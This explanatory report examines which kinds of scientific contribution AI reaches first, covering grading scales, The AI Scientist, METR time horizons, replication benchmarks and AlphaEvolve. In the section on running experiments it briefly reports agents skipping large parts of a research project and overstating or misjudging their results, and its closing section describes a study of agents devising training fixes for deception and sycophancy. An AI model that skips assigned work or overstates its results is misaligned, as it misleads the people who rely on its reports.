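# Which Kinds of Scientific Contribution AI Reaches First: Routine Experiments, New Techniques and New Theories

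## Three tiers of scientific work and the scales used to grade them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now search the scientific literature, write and run code, propose hypotheses and prove theorems, and some direct robots through laboratory experiments. People who study this work disagree about which kinds of scientific contribution AI will master first. A common forecast is that AI will reach three tiers of contribution one after another. A rival forecast is that AI will advance first wherever results are easy to check, regardless of their importance.

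The three tiers, each with an example from genetics, are:

- Routine experiments. These apply known methods to a question that someone has already posed. A laboratory that deletes one gene from yeast and measures how the cells then grow, to find out what the gene does, is running a routine experiment.
- Technique invention. This creates a method, algorithm, instrument or proof technique that others can reuse. In 1990 Stephen Altschul and colleagues published BLAST, an algorithm that searches large databases for genetic sequences similar to a given one.
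- Paradigm-level theory. This supplies a new framework of concepts that changes which questions a field asks and what counts as an answer. Gregor Mendel proposed in the 1860s that parents pass on traits in discrete units. Researchers who accepted this could ask which units an organism carries, and could treat the ratios of traits among its offspring as evidence.

The benefits of a technique often appear in later work by other people. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, credits the statistical methods and sequence databases of BLAST's era with making possible AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A new framework can explain old observations. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) lists Mendel's genetics, Newton's laws and plate tectonics as cases where the data often existed before the theory.

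### Kuhn's normal and revolutionary science

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, drew the older distinction behind these tiers in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In Kuhn's account, scientists spend most of their time on normal science, using a shared paradigm (a body of theory with accepted methods and model solutions) to solve puzzles they expect it to be able to solve. Kuhn called findings that don't fit the paradigm anomalies, and held that a build-up of serious ones can put a field into crisis. In the revolutionary science that follows, rival frameworks compete and the field eventually moves to a new one. *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021), which proposes building AI that makes Nobel-quality discoveries, stresses that scientists in a Kuhnian shift have to replace a whole set of knowledge at once, because the two paradigms share no common measure.

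In Kuhn's scheme, routine experiments belong to normal science and paradigm-level theory belongs to revolutionary science, but inventing techniques has no settled place. BLAST changed which comparisons geneticists could practically make without changing the theory of inheritance. Other techniques upset whole fields. In *Science Needs Scientists*, Georgescu recalls that Douglas Robertson used the term "phase change" in 2003 for radical change that a new instrument makes possible. This range of effects is the main reason for using three tiers instead of Kuhn's two kinds of science.

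Writers on AI have drawn distinctions similar to Kuhn's. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) separates the "easy" problem of optimising a task that someone has already defined from the "hard" problem of working out which problem is worth defining. On this view, Einstein did more than optimise better than other physicists. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, distinguish discoveries that reveal a gap in knowledge, as an anomaly does, from discoveries that bridge a gap someone has already specified.

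### Significance and autonomy

Any result that involves AI can be judged on its significance, which is how much it matters to its field, and on its autonomy, which is how much of the work the AI system did without human ideas or decisions. Either measure is a poor guide to the other. King points out that a system working within limits set by people may make an important discovery, while a fully independent one may produce trivial or incorrect work.

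Much of the current work involves agents, which are AI models that plan and take many steps with tools, such as running code. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a system as a research agent only if it, rather than a human, chooses the next action within at least one stage of the research.

Public arguments tend to confuse how autonomous an AI system is with how important its findings are. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced on 23 September 2026 that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first "discovery" in molecular biology. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), some observers objected to treating the system as a discoverer rather than an instrument like a microscope, arguing that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools. That objection concerns autonomy,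 so someone could accept it in full and still think the finding important.

### Google DeepMind's grid for mathematics

Google DeepMind's mathematicians put the two questions on two axes. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, propose five levels of significance and three of autonomy, and use the grid to classify results that involved Aletheia, their agent for mathematical research. The autonomy levels are:

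- H, primarily human. The AI's part is minor, such as a literature search or a routine proof that the human author could have supplied.
- C, collaboration. People and AI both contribute something essential.
- A, essentially autonomous. The AI generates the core mathematical content without essential human intervention, although people may pose the question and write up the answer.

| Significance | Criterion | H | C | A |
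|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Negligible novelty | Suits a contest or a doctoral student's exercise | | | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1: Minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a professional paper | | | Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2: Publication grade | Publishable in a research journal in good standing | Arithmetic volumes; complexity bounds | Independence polynomials; a generalisation of Erdős 1051 | Eigenweights |
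| 3: Major advance | Belongs in one of the top five general mathematics journals | | | |
| 4: Landmark breakthrough | Of generational importance | | | |

The numbered problems come from a public database of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The eigenweights paper calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry. It earned an A because Aletheia found the whole argument, using methods from a branch of mathematics that the people who posed the question did not know well.

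Feng and colleagues deliberately made Level 2 wide enough to cover most papers that professional mathematicians write, from very minor to extremely influential, to avoid disputes over how to rank human work. A grade of A2 therefore does not mean that AI has matched human mathematicians. The two empty rows at the bottom show the situation in February 2026 and were soon out of date. By July, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, was citing the unit distance problem, a question about how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane, as an example of significant autonomous work by AI.

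### Epoch AI's notability tiers

Epoch AI's scale belongs to a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. FrontierMath: Open Problems, launched in July 2026, consists of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. An editorial board of three mathematicians reviews each one for notability. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four grades:

- Moderately interesting. Someone posed the problem at least ten years ago and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It connects to broader questions but is no large research programme's priority.
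- Solid result. A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical output addressed problems of this calibre. Few people outside the subfield would take much interest.
- Major advance. The typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and would probably make time to understand the outline of the solution.
- Breakthrough. The typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it, and it would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

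These definitions depend on who would pay attention to the work, while DeepMind's depend mostly on where it would be published. The two scales also use "breakthrough" for different levels of achievement. DeepMind's "landmark breakthrough" comes perhaps once in a generation, while an Epoch AI "breakthrough" need only compete for the best work of one year.

Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that decides whether a proposed solution is correct. Typically the solver must construct a precisely specified object that is very hard to find but much easier to check, such as a whole-number solution to an equation. Some verifiers accept strong numerical evidence in place of a proof. For example, a system that factors certain very large integers within a time limit has almost certainly found a new method, even though nobody has proved that the method works in general.

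Epoch AI chose not to use Lean, a computer language for writing mathematical proofs that a program can check step by step. Some of the problems are hard to express in Lean today, and Epoch AI wanted to test mathematical ability separately from the skill of translating mathematics into code. Epoch AI acknowledges that its own method skews the benchmark towards combinatorics, number theory and explicit constructions, and that AI may be especially well suited to such problems. Any comparison of the two forecasts based on this benchmark is also limited to problems whose solutions can be checked.

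### Levels of autonomy across the sciences

King's scale covers all of science and measures autonomy only.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Performs the calculations and searches that people request | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: Task autonomy | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task and interpret the result |
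| 2: Workflow autonomy | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and intervene repeatedly |
| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Selects and runs experiments and updates a model, within a set question | Specify the objective, the permitted actions and the limits |
| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Formulates subsidiary questions, tests hypotheses and reports conclusions in a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
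| 5: Open-ended autonomy | Identifies important problems, and creates new concepts and experimental methods | Stay out of the discovery process |

Adam, a robot scientist that King and colleagues built in the 2000s, fits the description of level 3. It chose experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses about yeast genes, carried them out with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. People set the domain and the actions it could take.

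Another scale, from *AutoResearch AI* (2026), grades autonomy from L0 to L4. Its main boundary is between L2, where the AI executes the work and people verify it, and L3, where the AI produces credible results without people inspecting each step. The survey places current systems at L2, including those that go from an idea to a finished manuscript. *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) grades autonomy separately for each stage of the workflow, so one system can have a high grade for data analysis and a low one for choosing a hypothesis. A single grade for a whole system hides that difference, so comparing scales is risky even where their numbers match.

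### Keplerian, Edisonian and Einsteinian AI

Ying, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science*, name three "evolutionary tiers" of AI capability after Johannes Kepler, Thomas Edison and Albert Einstein. DeepModeling's *Manifesto* uses "Keplerian" for the data-driven approach of extracting rules or trends, and contrasts it with "Newtonian" work from first principles. "Edisonian" usually refers to invention by systematic trial and error. "Einsteinian" suggests a new theory like relativity.

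Only the Einsteinian label fits its tier well, since Einsteinian work is paradigm-level theory. Edisonian work overlaps with technique invention, but a long series of trials can also yield one good material or device without producing a method that others can reuse. The Keplerian label fits worst. Kepler's laws described new regularities, which goes well beyond routine measurement, but they did not explain why planets move as they do. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, the journalist 张 (2026) describes the further step that Newton took, which was to decide which phenomena needed explaining and then propose a new framework.

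A scale for physics handles this case better. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries into new solutions or capabilities (category A), new equations or laws (B) and new mathematical frameworks (C). Transistors fall under A, Kepler's laws under B and calculus under C. The paper's AI examples include protein folding and weather prediction for A, and a formula for the concentration of dark matter for B. It had a question mark in place of an AI example for C as of July 2026.

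They also dispute the historical order that labels like these suggest. Early AI programs for physics searched for explicit equations, as Kepler did. The prominent recent systems predict accurately without an equation, more like the astronomers who forecast eclipses from cycles long before Kepler. On this reading, AI's best-known contributions to physics have become more useful but provide less understanding.

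### Where the scales fit the three tiers

DeepMind's and Epoch AI's scales measure a contribution's significance, which does not determine its tier. Shalyt and colleagues use general relativity as an example. The theory is a new framework, while the Schwarzschild metric belongs nearer to category A because it is one particular solution of the theory's equations, even though it led physicists to black holes.

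Mathematics now has the same mismatch. Epoch AI wrote in July 2026 that even the most impressive AI contributions so far had applied known techniques. By the definitions above, a proof that applies known techniques to an existing conjecture belongs to the first tier, even if "routine" sounds like an odd word for it. That classification is debatable. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Nature* that AI's refutation of an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture in May 2026 was real conceptual progress. According to 张, Mullainathan saw small new abstractions in the argument, along with ideas already in the literature. If other mathematicians can reuse those abstractions, some of the work was technique invention.

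King's scale has the opposite problem. King says the levels do not measure scientific merit, but this is true only of levels 0 to 4. Level 5 requires a system to create new concepts and experimental methods, which is work in the second and third tiers. A system that ran routine experiments for years without human help would not qualify, so level 5 cannot serve as an independent measure of autonomy when assessing which tier AI has reached.

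### Three meanings of "reached"

Forecasts about AI and science often turn on the word "reached", which can mean at least three things:

- Done once. At least one AI system has produced at least one contribution of the kind, at a stated level of autonomy. Epoch AI calls this an existence proof.
- Done reliably. AI systems succeed on a large share of a set of tasks that someone fixed in advance. Epoch AI speaks of supplying a "denominator", because a list of successes says nothing about the number of failures.
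- Done more cheaply than by people. The cost of a correct result, with the failures and the checking included, is lower than the cost of getting the same result from people.

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, an AI working alone, on all 700 Erdős problems that the database then listed as open. It returned 212 possible solutions. Mathematicians could grade 200 of them definitely as right or wrong, and found 137 fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those answered a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Of the remaining 13, nine were for problems that already had a solution in the literature. In the other four, Aletheia solved two problems in full for the first time, and parts of two more.

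By the first meaning, AI reached this kind of work no later than December 2025. By the second, it had not, because the trial produced full solutions to only two of 700 problems, about 0.3%, and Feng and colleagues described successes as rare. The trial gives no date for the third meaning, because they did not publish a comparison of its costs with those of human work. They do show that much of the effort fell to mathematicians, who had to deal with about 16 candidate solutions for every one that answered the intended question.

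Simple arithmetic connects the second meaning to the third. Let *c* be the average cost of one attempt, *v* the average cost of checking it, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the cost of getting the same result from people. If the checks are accurate, AI is cheaper when

(*c* + *v*) / *p* < *h*.

When *p* is 2 in 700, an attempt and its check must together cost less than 1/350 of what people would cost. That is hard to achieve if an expert has to read every answer. If a program does the checking, *v* is close to zero, and AI may become cheaper than people at a task while it still fails nearly every time.

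### The two forecasts

The tier-by-tier forecast is that, in any one field and under any single definition of "reached", AI reaches routine experiments first, technique invention second and paradigm-level theory last. To differ from its rival, the forecast must also include the claim that this order holds among results that are equally difficult to check. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, offers a reason to expect such an order, arguing that AI has mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and is quickly mastering deduction (formal proof), but lacks a mechanism for abduction (inventing new explanations). The forecast is wrong for a field if AI can reliably invent techniques there before it can reliably carry out routine experiments.

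The checkability forecast is that AI will reach results that are cheap and quick to check before those that are expensive or slow, both within a field and across fields. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the contrast behind this forecast. In mathematics and program search, a computer can test a candidate solution at almost no cost, so AI can generate and score huge numbers of them, whereas each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Among results that take the same money and time to check, the tier should make no difference to when AI reaches them, so the forecast is wrong if AI consistently reaches the lower tiers first.

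"Cost of checking" here means the time and money that someone who did not produce a result needs to establish that it is correct and answers the intended question. The second condition is needed because the 50 valid Aletheia solutions did not answer the intended question. A result's field is a poor guide to this cost. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that mathematicians were still examining a 166-page claimed result on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, when hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts appeared. Anyone testing the forecast should estimate the cost before the result arrives, since it is tempting to call a problem easy to check once AI has solved it.

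Most cases cannot show which of the two forecasts is better, because higher-tier work is usually harder to check. Under both, AI would run a standard computer simulation early and replace a theory of gravity late. The informative cases are important work that is easy to check and unimportant work that is hard to check.

One of Epoch AI's problems amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous claim about the four-dimensional sphere. A solution would be important and might need a new technique, but a program could check it. By contrast, a trial of whether a standard drug prevents a disease over ten years in one more group of patients would produce a modest result that is hard to check. The trial would use known methods to answer a question someone has already posed, but confirming the answer would take years of follow-up.

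| Result | Tier-by-tier forecast | Checkability forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Important, needs a new technique, easy to check | AI reaches it later | AI reaches it earlier |
| Modest, uses known methods, hard to check | AI reaches it earlier | AI reaches it later |

The condition about a new technique matters because if AI settled the important problem with known methods, the result would be first-tier work, and its early arrival would not be evidence against either forecast. Epoch AI expects to learn which of its problems needed new theory only by analysing the solutions afterwards, so a defender of the tier-by-tier forecast could describe any method that AI had used as a known one. The fairest safeguard is to have mathematicians classify the methods without being told whether a person or a machine found the solution.

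## Running routine experiments

Under both forecasts, AI should reach routine experiments early if they run entirely on a computer. Most evidence on whether this has happened comes from machine learning, where an experiment usually means training a program on data and measuring how well it performs.

### What an agent does, and where errors enter

Suppose someone asks an agent to test whether a change in training makes an image classifier more accurate. The agent works through six steps and can go wrong at any of them.

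1. Reading the prior work. The agent searches the literature, reads any code and data it has, and writes a plan. It may overlook an earlier study, or a detail of the method that a paper mentions only briefly.
2. Writing the code. The agent writes programs that load the data, train the classifier with and without the change, and record the accuracy. The code may run smoothly while testing something other than the intended idea. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, list this among the common failures of their own system.
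3. Running it. The agent starts the programs, within a limit on time and computing power. It may do too little. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an early 2026 account by an AI safety organisation (SWE means software engineering), describes a model that often skipped large parts of a research project.
4. Debugging. When a program crashes, the agent reads the error message, changes the code and tries again. A change that stops the crash can also alter the experiment, for example by leaving out the images that caused it.
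5. Analysing the results. The agent compares the two classifiers and repeats the runs to see how much the accuracy varies by chance. It may mistake a chance difference for a real one. In Redwood Research's projects, poor judgement was the biggest obstacle, and agents sometimes considered a result good when it wasn't.
6. Writing up. The agent drafts the text, figures and references. Lu and colleagues found inaccurate citations and duplicated figures, and agents may also overstate their results.

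Crashes are the easiest errors to fix, because the agent receives an error message and can try again. Code that runs but tests the wrong idea produces no error message, so the mistake can reach the finished paper unnoticed. Experts may reject an agent's conclusions even when the engineering is sound.

### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with university researchers, carries out all six steps and also chooses what to test. People name a subfield of machine learning, and the system proposes hypotheses within it. Lu and colleagues described it in *Nature* in March 2026. It used models from 2025 or earlier, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, so its results are best read as a record of what AI could do in 2025.

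In the template-based mode, people supply working code, such as a program that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The system suggests variations, rates each one for interest, novelty and feasibility, and discards any that closely resemble published work. It then plans up to five experiments and runs them in order, with a limit of two hours each. If an experiment crashes, a coding assistant can try up to four times to fix it.

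In the open-ended mode, which Lu and colleagues call template-free, the system writes its own starting code. It works in four stages: building a basic prototype, tuning the settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method to see which ones matter. Within each stage it searches over many versions of the experiment:

- The system writes a plan and code for several versions and runs them at the same time.
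- It marks a version as buggy if the code fails, or if a model that inspects the graphs finds a fault such as a missing label.
- It chooses which versions to develop further. Sometimes it picks a buggy one to repair. Otherwise it picks a promising one to improve, using another model's assessment of the results.
- At the end of the stage, a model selects the best version as the starting point for the next stage.

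In one run, the system tested whether slower learning in parts of a neural network would stop an image classifier from relying on shortcuts such as colour. It built a set of handwritten digits in which colour was a misleading clue, and fixed a crash. It then added photographs of faces and rebalanced the digits so that every combination of colour and digit had examples. A complete run, including the paper, typically takes between several hours and more than 15 hours.

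### The automated reviewer

Lu and colleagues also built an Automated Reviewer to grade the papers. A model writes five separate reviews using the guidelines of a leading conference, then combines them into a decision to accept or reject. They tested it on papers that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had already accepted or rejected. They compared the results with a 2021 experiment in which another conference had two human committees review the same set of papers.

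| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The 2025 papers matter most because the model could not have seen the decisions on them during training. The Automated Reviewer matches people on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on papers the conference accepted and papers it rejected. But the Automated Reviewer is much more lenient than people. It accepted about half of the papers the conference rejected, which is a serious weakness in a tool for filtering out bad research.

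Lu and colleagues also report that The AI Scientist writes better papers when it uses newer models or tries more versions of an experiment. Both trends are probably real, but they are based on scores from the Automated Reviewer, which grades leniently.

### The workshop paper

To test the system with human reviewers, Lu and colleagues submitted three papers from the open-ended mode to a workshop at ICLR 2025. The organisers agreed and told reviewers that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. Two of the papers fell short, but the third received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any AI paper, but the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it otherwise.

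The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three ordinary submissions each had a 70% chance, about two would get in on average, and one or none would get in 22% of the time. One acceptance in three is slightly worse than ordinary submissions would average, but three papers are too few to show a real difference. Lu and colleagues reviewed the three papers themselves and concluded that none met the main conference's standard.

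Lu and colleagues also helped choose the papers by picking the most promising outputs at each stage and checking that the code for the final three correctly implemented the idea. They point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers along with others, at a greater total cost. That is a fair defence of the claim that AI did the research, but it does not show how often the system produces an acceptable paper. The researchers were also looking for the kind of silent error that the system tends to miss.

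The workshop's theme also helped, because it invited interesting negative results and the successful paper reported an idea that had failed. Reviewers usually judge a paper by reading it, without rerunning the experiments. The test shows that AI can carry a small study from idea to manuscript and satisfy specialists who read it, but it is weaker evidence that the findings are correct.

### METR's time horizon

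One good paper is weak evidence of reliability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has built several sets of tasks that measure how reliably AI does software and machine learning work.

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven machine learning problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents used o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the experts' lead on longer work is weak evidence about current models. METR later added RE-Bench tasks to a larger collection, which was nearly too easy for the best models by March 2026.

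METR uses that collection to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

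*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *P* is the model's chance of success, *h* is its 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which *P* is one half), and *β* is how sharply *P* falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* / 4^(1/*β*). If *β* were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 10 hours.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long agents work on them, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. It also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

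### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This time horizon, the length of task that models can finish, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), though METR has changed its tasks since then.

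The update also included tasks that depend on judgement, on which the models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is a shortage of long tasks. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are also estimates, and Cotra notes that for long tasks METR has more often had to guess how long humans take.

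ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the rate of progress is better established than the length of the horizons.

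Progress may be uneven even when the doubling time is stable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to compare how long tasks take humans with how difficult they are for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

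The choice of tasks probably matters most. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while ordinary research depends on background knowledge and has less definite goals. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimated METR horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. At 80% success, the METR estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply internal horizons of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred the METR figures from a general index of AI capability. Critics also noted that if the companies' data include many impossible tasks, the models would look worse than they are. But Hong (2026) also found a shortfall in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, where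 none of the six models tested on real tasks from Epoch AI's work met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Redwood Research estimated in March 2026 that agents' 50% horizon was between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The horizon is longer because an agent can write tests and keep improving its program until it passes them, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. In two large software projects, agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard problem in AI research, they made between a few days' and just over a week's progress, partly because they were poor at deciding which ideas to pursue. Much of the software work applied known methods, as routine experiments do, so its long horizon supports the checkability forecast.

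### Replicating published results

Replication is a closer test of routine experiments. The original researchers have published an answer, so a grader can compare the agent's result with it. Benchmarks define success differently, and Ding and colleagues group their checks into three kinds: whether the code runs, whether its output matches the published result, and whether the work meets a detailed marking scheme. A high score on the first check is the least informative, because code can run without errors and still produce the wrong answer.

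In October 2026, Wu, Tu and colleagues tested ten agent configurations on 93 tasks from 12 research areas (*PAPERBENCHX*). Each task required the agent to turn a published claim into a working procedure, with evidence that others could verify. The best configuration scored 59% with partial credit, but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 results (14%). On 71 tasks, no configuration fully succeeded. Agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, but they were weakest at validating the results. Taking more steps did not necessarily help.

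*RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark from September, shows how much depends on what the original researchers released. It covers machine learning papers, and these are the results for the strongest agent tested:

| What the agent has to do | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|
| Run the released code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Train the model again, using the released code and data | 27% |
| Write the code from the paper's description | 12% |

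The agent used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the leading American models might do better. Some failures may also come from the papers themselves, since published machine learning results are often hard for anyone to reproduce. Neither explains why the rate falls so far when the code is missing. The agent is much worse at writing an experiment from a description than at running existing code.

### Which meanings of "reached" apply

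AI has reached routine computational experiments in the first sense of "reached", meaning that it has done one. By 2025, The AI Scientist had run a study and written a paper that reviewers scored above the acceptance threshold. People chose the broad topic and selected the paper but did not alter the work. The system ran no physical experiments, which would need people or a robotic laboratory.

AI can reliably do only some routine experiments. Models now complete many well-specified tasks that a program can score, including some that take a person days, but they do not reliably reproduce whole studies, even when the researchers have released everything needed. A 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is also a low standard for an experiment that other work will depend on.

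Whether AI can run routine experiments more cheaply than people depends mostly on the cost of checking its work. With a success rate of 14%, as on PAPERBENCHX, an attempt and its check must together cost less than about a seventh of what a person would cost. Running the agent may well cost less than that. But checking a new experiment is harder than grading the benchmark, because there is no published result to compare with. If a specialist needs a day to check each attempt at a week's work, checking alone takes a fifth of the time a person would need, which is over the limit, and the specialist would do better to run the experiment without AI.

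Checking the results can be expensive even when the attempts are cheap. *PaperRepro* (2026) describes a system that rates the reproducibility of social science papers from one to four. It gave the right score for 44.6% of 112 papers, at a cost of $1.93 per paper, or about $4.30 per correct score. But someone would have to try to reproduce the papers to find out which scores were correct. AI is probably already cheaper where automatic tests catch most mistakes, as in Redwood Research's software projects. Its current success rates are usually too low to save money on experiments that a specialist has to check by hand.

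## Inventing new techniques

AI systems have tried to invent techniques by two routes:

- Searching for a better score. People choose a problem and write a program that scores solutions, and the AI system tries many candidates. The result may be useful only for that problem, such as a faster way of running one calculation on one type of chip.
- Devising a method that carries over. The AI system has to find something that also works on problems, data or models that it was not developed on. A general way of training neural networks is a technique of this kind.

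A search sometimes produces a method that also works on other problems, but a high score on the original problem does not prove that it will. Someone has to try the method elsewhere, so work on the second route takes more effort to check.

### AlphaEvolve

The best-known example of the first route is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May. It improves computer programs by a process modelled on natural selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies the system to mathematics, describes its two main parts as a language model that varies the programs and an evaluator that scores them.

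*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out how a search works. A person first supplies instructions, a starting program and the evaluator. The system then repeats four steps:

1. Select. It takes some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. Propose. A language model edits the programs.
3. Score. The system compiles the new versions and runs the evaluator on them.
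4. Keep. It adds only the highest-ranked correct programs to the database.

If AlphaEvolve kept only the top-scoring programs, its search could get stuck on small variations of one idea, so it also preserves variety. It can evolve several separate populations, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

Google Cloud reports that a scheduling method found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made a kernel (a low-level program that runs one operation on a chip) 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The overall gain was small because the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of the training time.

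By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had also reduced "write amplification" in Google's Spanner database by 20%, according to Google DeepMind (2026). Write amplification is the amount of data a database writes to storage divided by the amount it was asked to write. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

Some of these results count as new techniques. The scheduling method keeps saving resources as new jobs arrive, so it works on more than the examples used to develop it. The faster kernel is a borderline case because its value depends on one model's architecture and the chips that model runs on.

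The search loop can run without Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. The loop still depends on its evaluator, and writing a good one can be a large part of the research. The experts studied in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months adjusting their goals and scoring before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. They often realized only after the experiments had begun that they had forgotten to specify a constraint.

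### Agents that fix alignment failures

AlphaEvolve's evaluator usually scores a program directly. In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study in which AI agents had to invent ways of training other AI models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of unwanted behaviour that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with harmful requests.

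For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then used the method to train a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about half an hour on one GPU (the type of chip that most AI training uses). A separate program scored the trained model and shared the score with all five agents.

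For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before this training, and a perfect score is 1. The agents tried to close the gap between the two on three to five benchmarks, and their goal was to raise the geometric mean of the shares they closed. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gets zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%. An agent therefore can't succeed by improving only its score on the easiest benchmark.

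Chen and colleagues hid the test questions from the agents, along with one whole additional benchmark for each failure. On the hidden benchmarks, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also held when the selected methods were applied to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimised for a single benchmark, the result did not generalise. Searching for a better score can therefore produce a method that generalises, provided the score combines sufficiently different tests.

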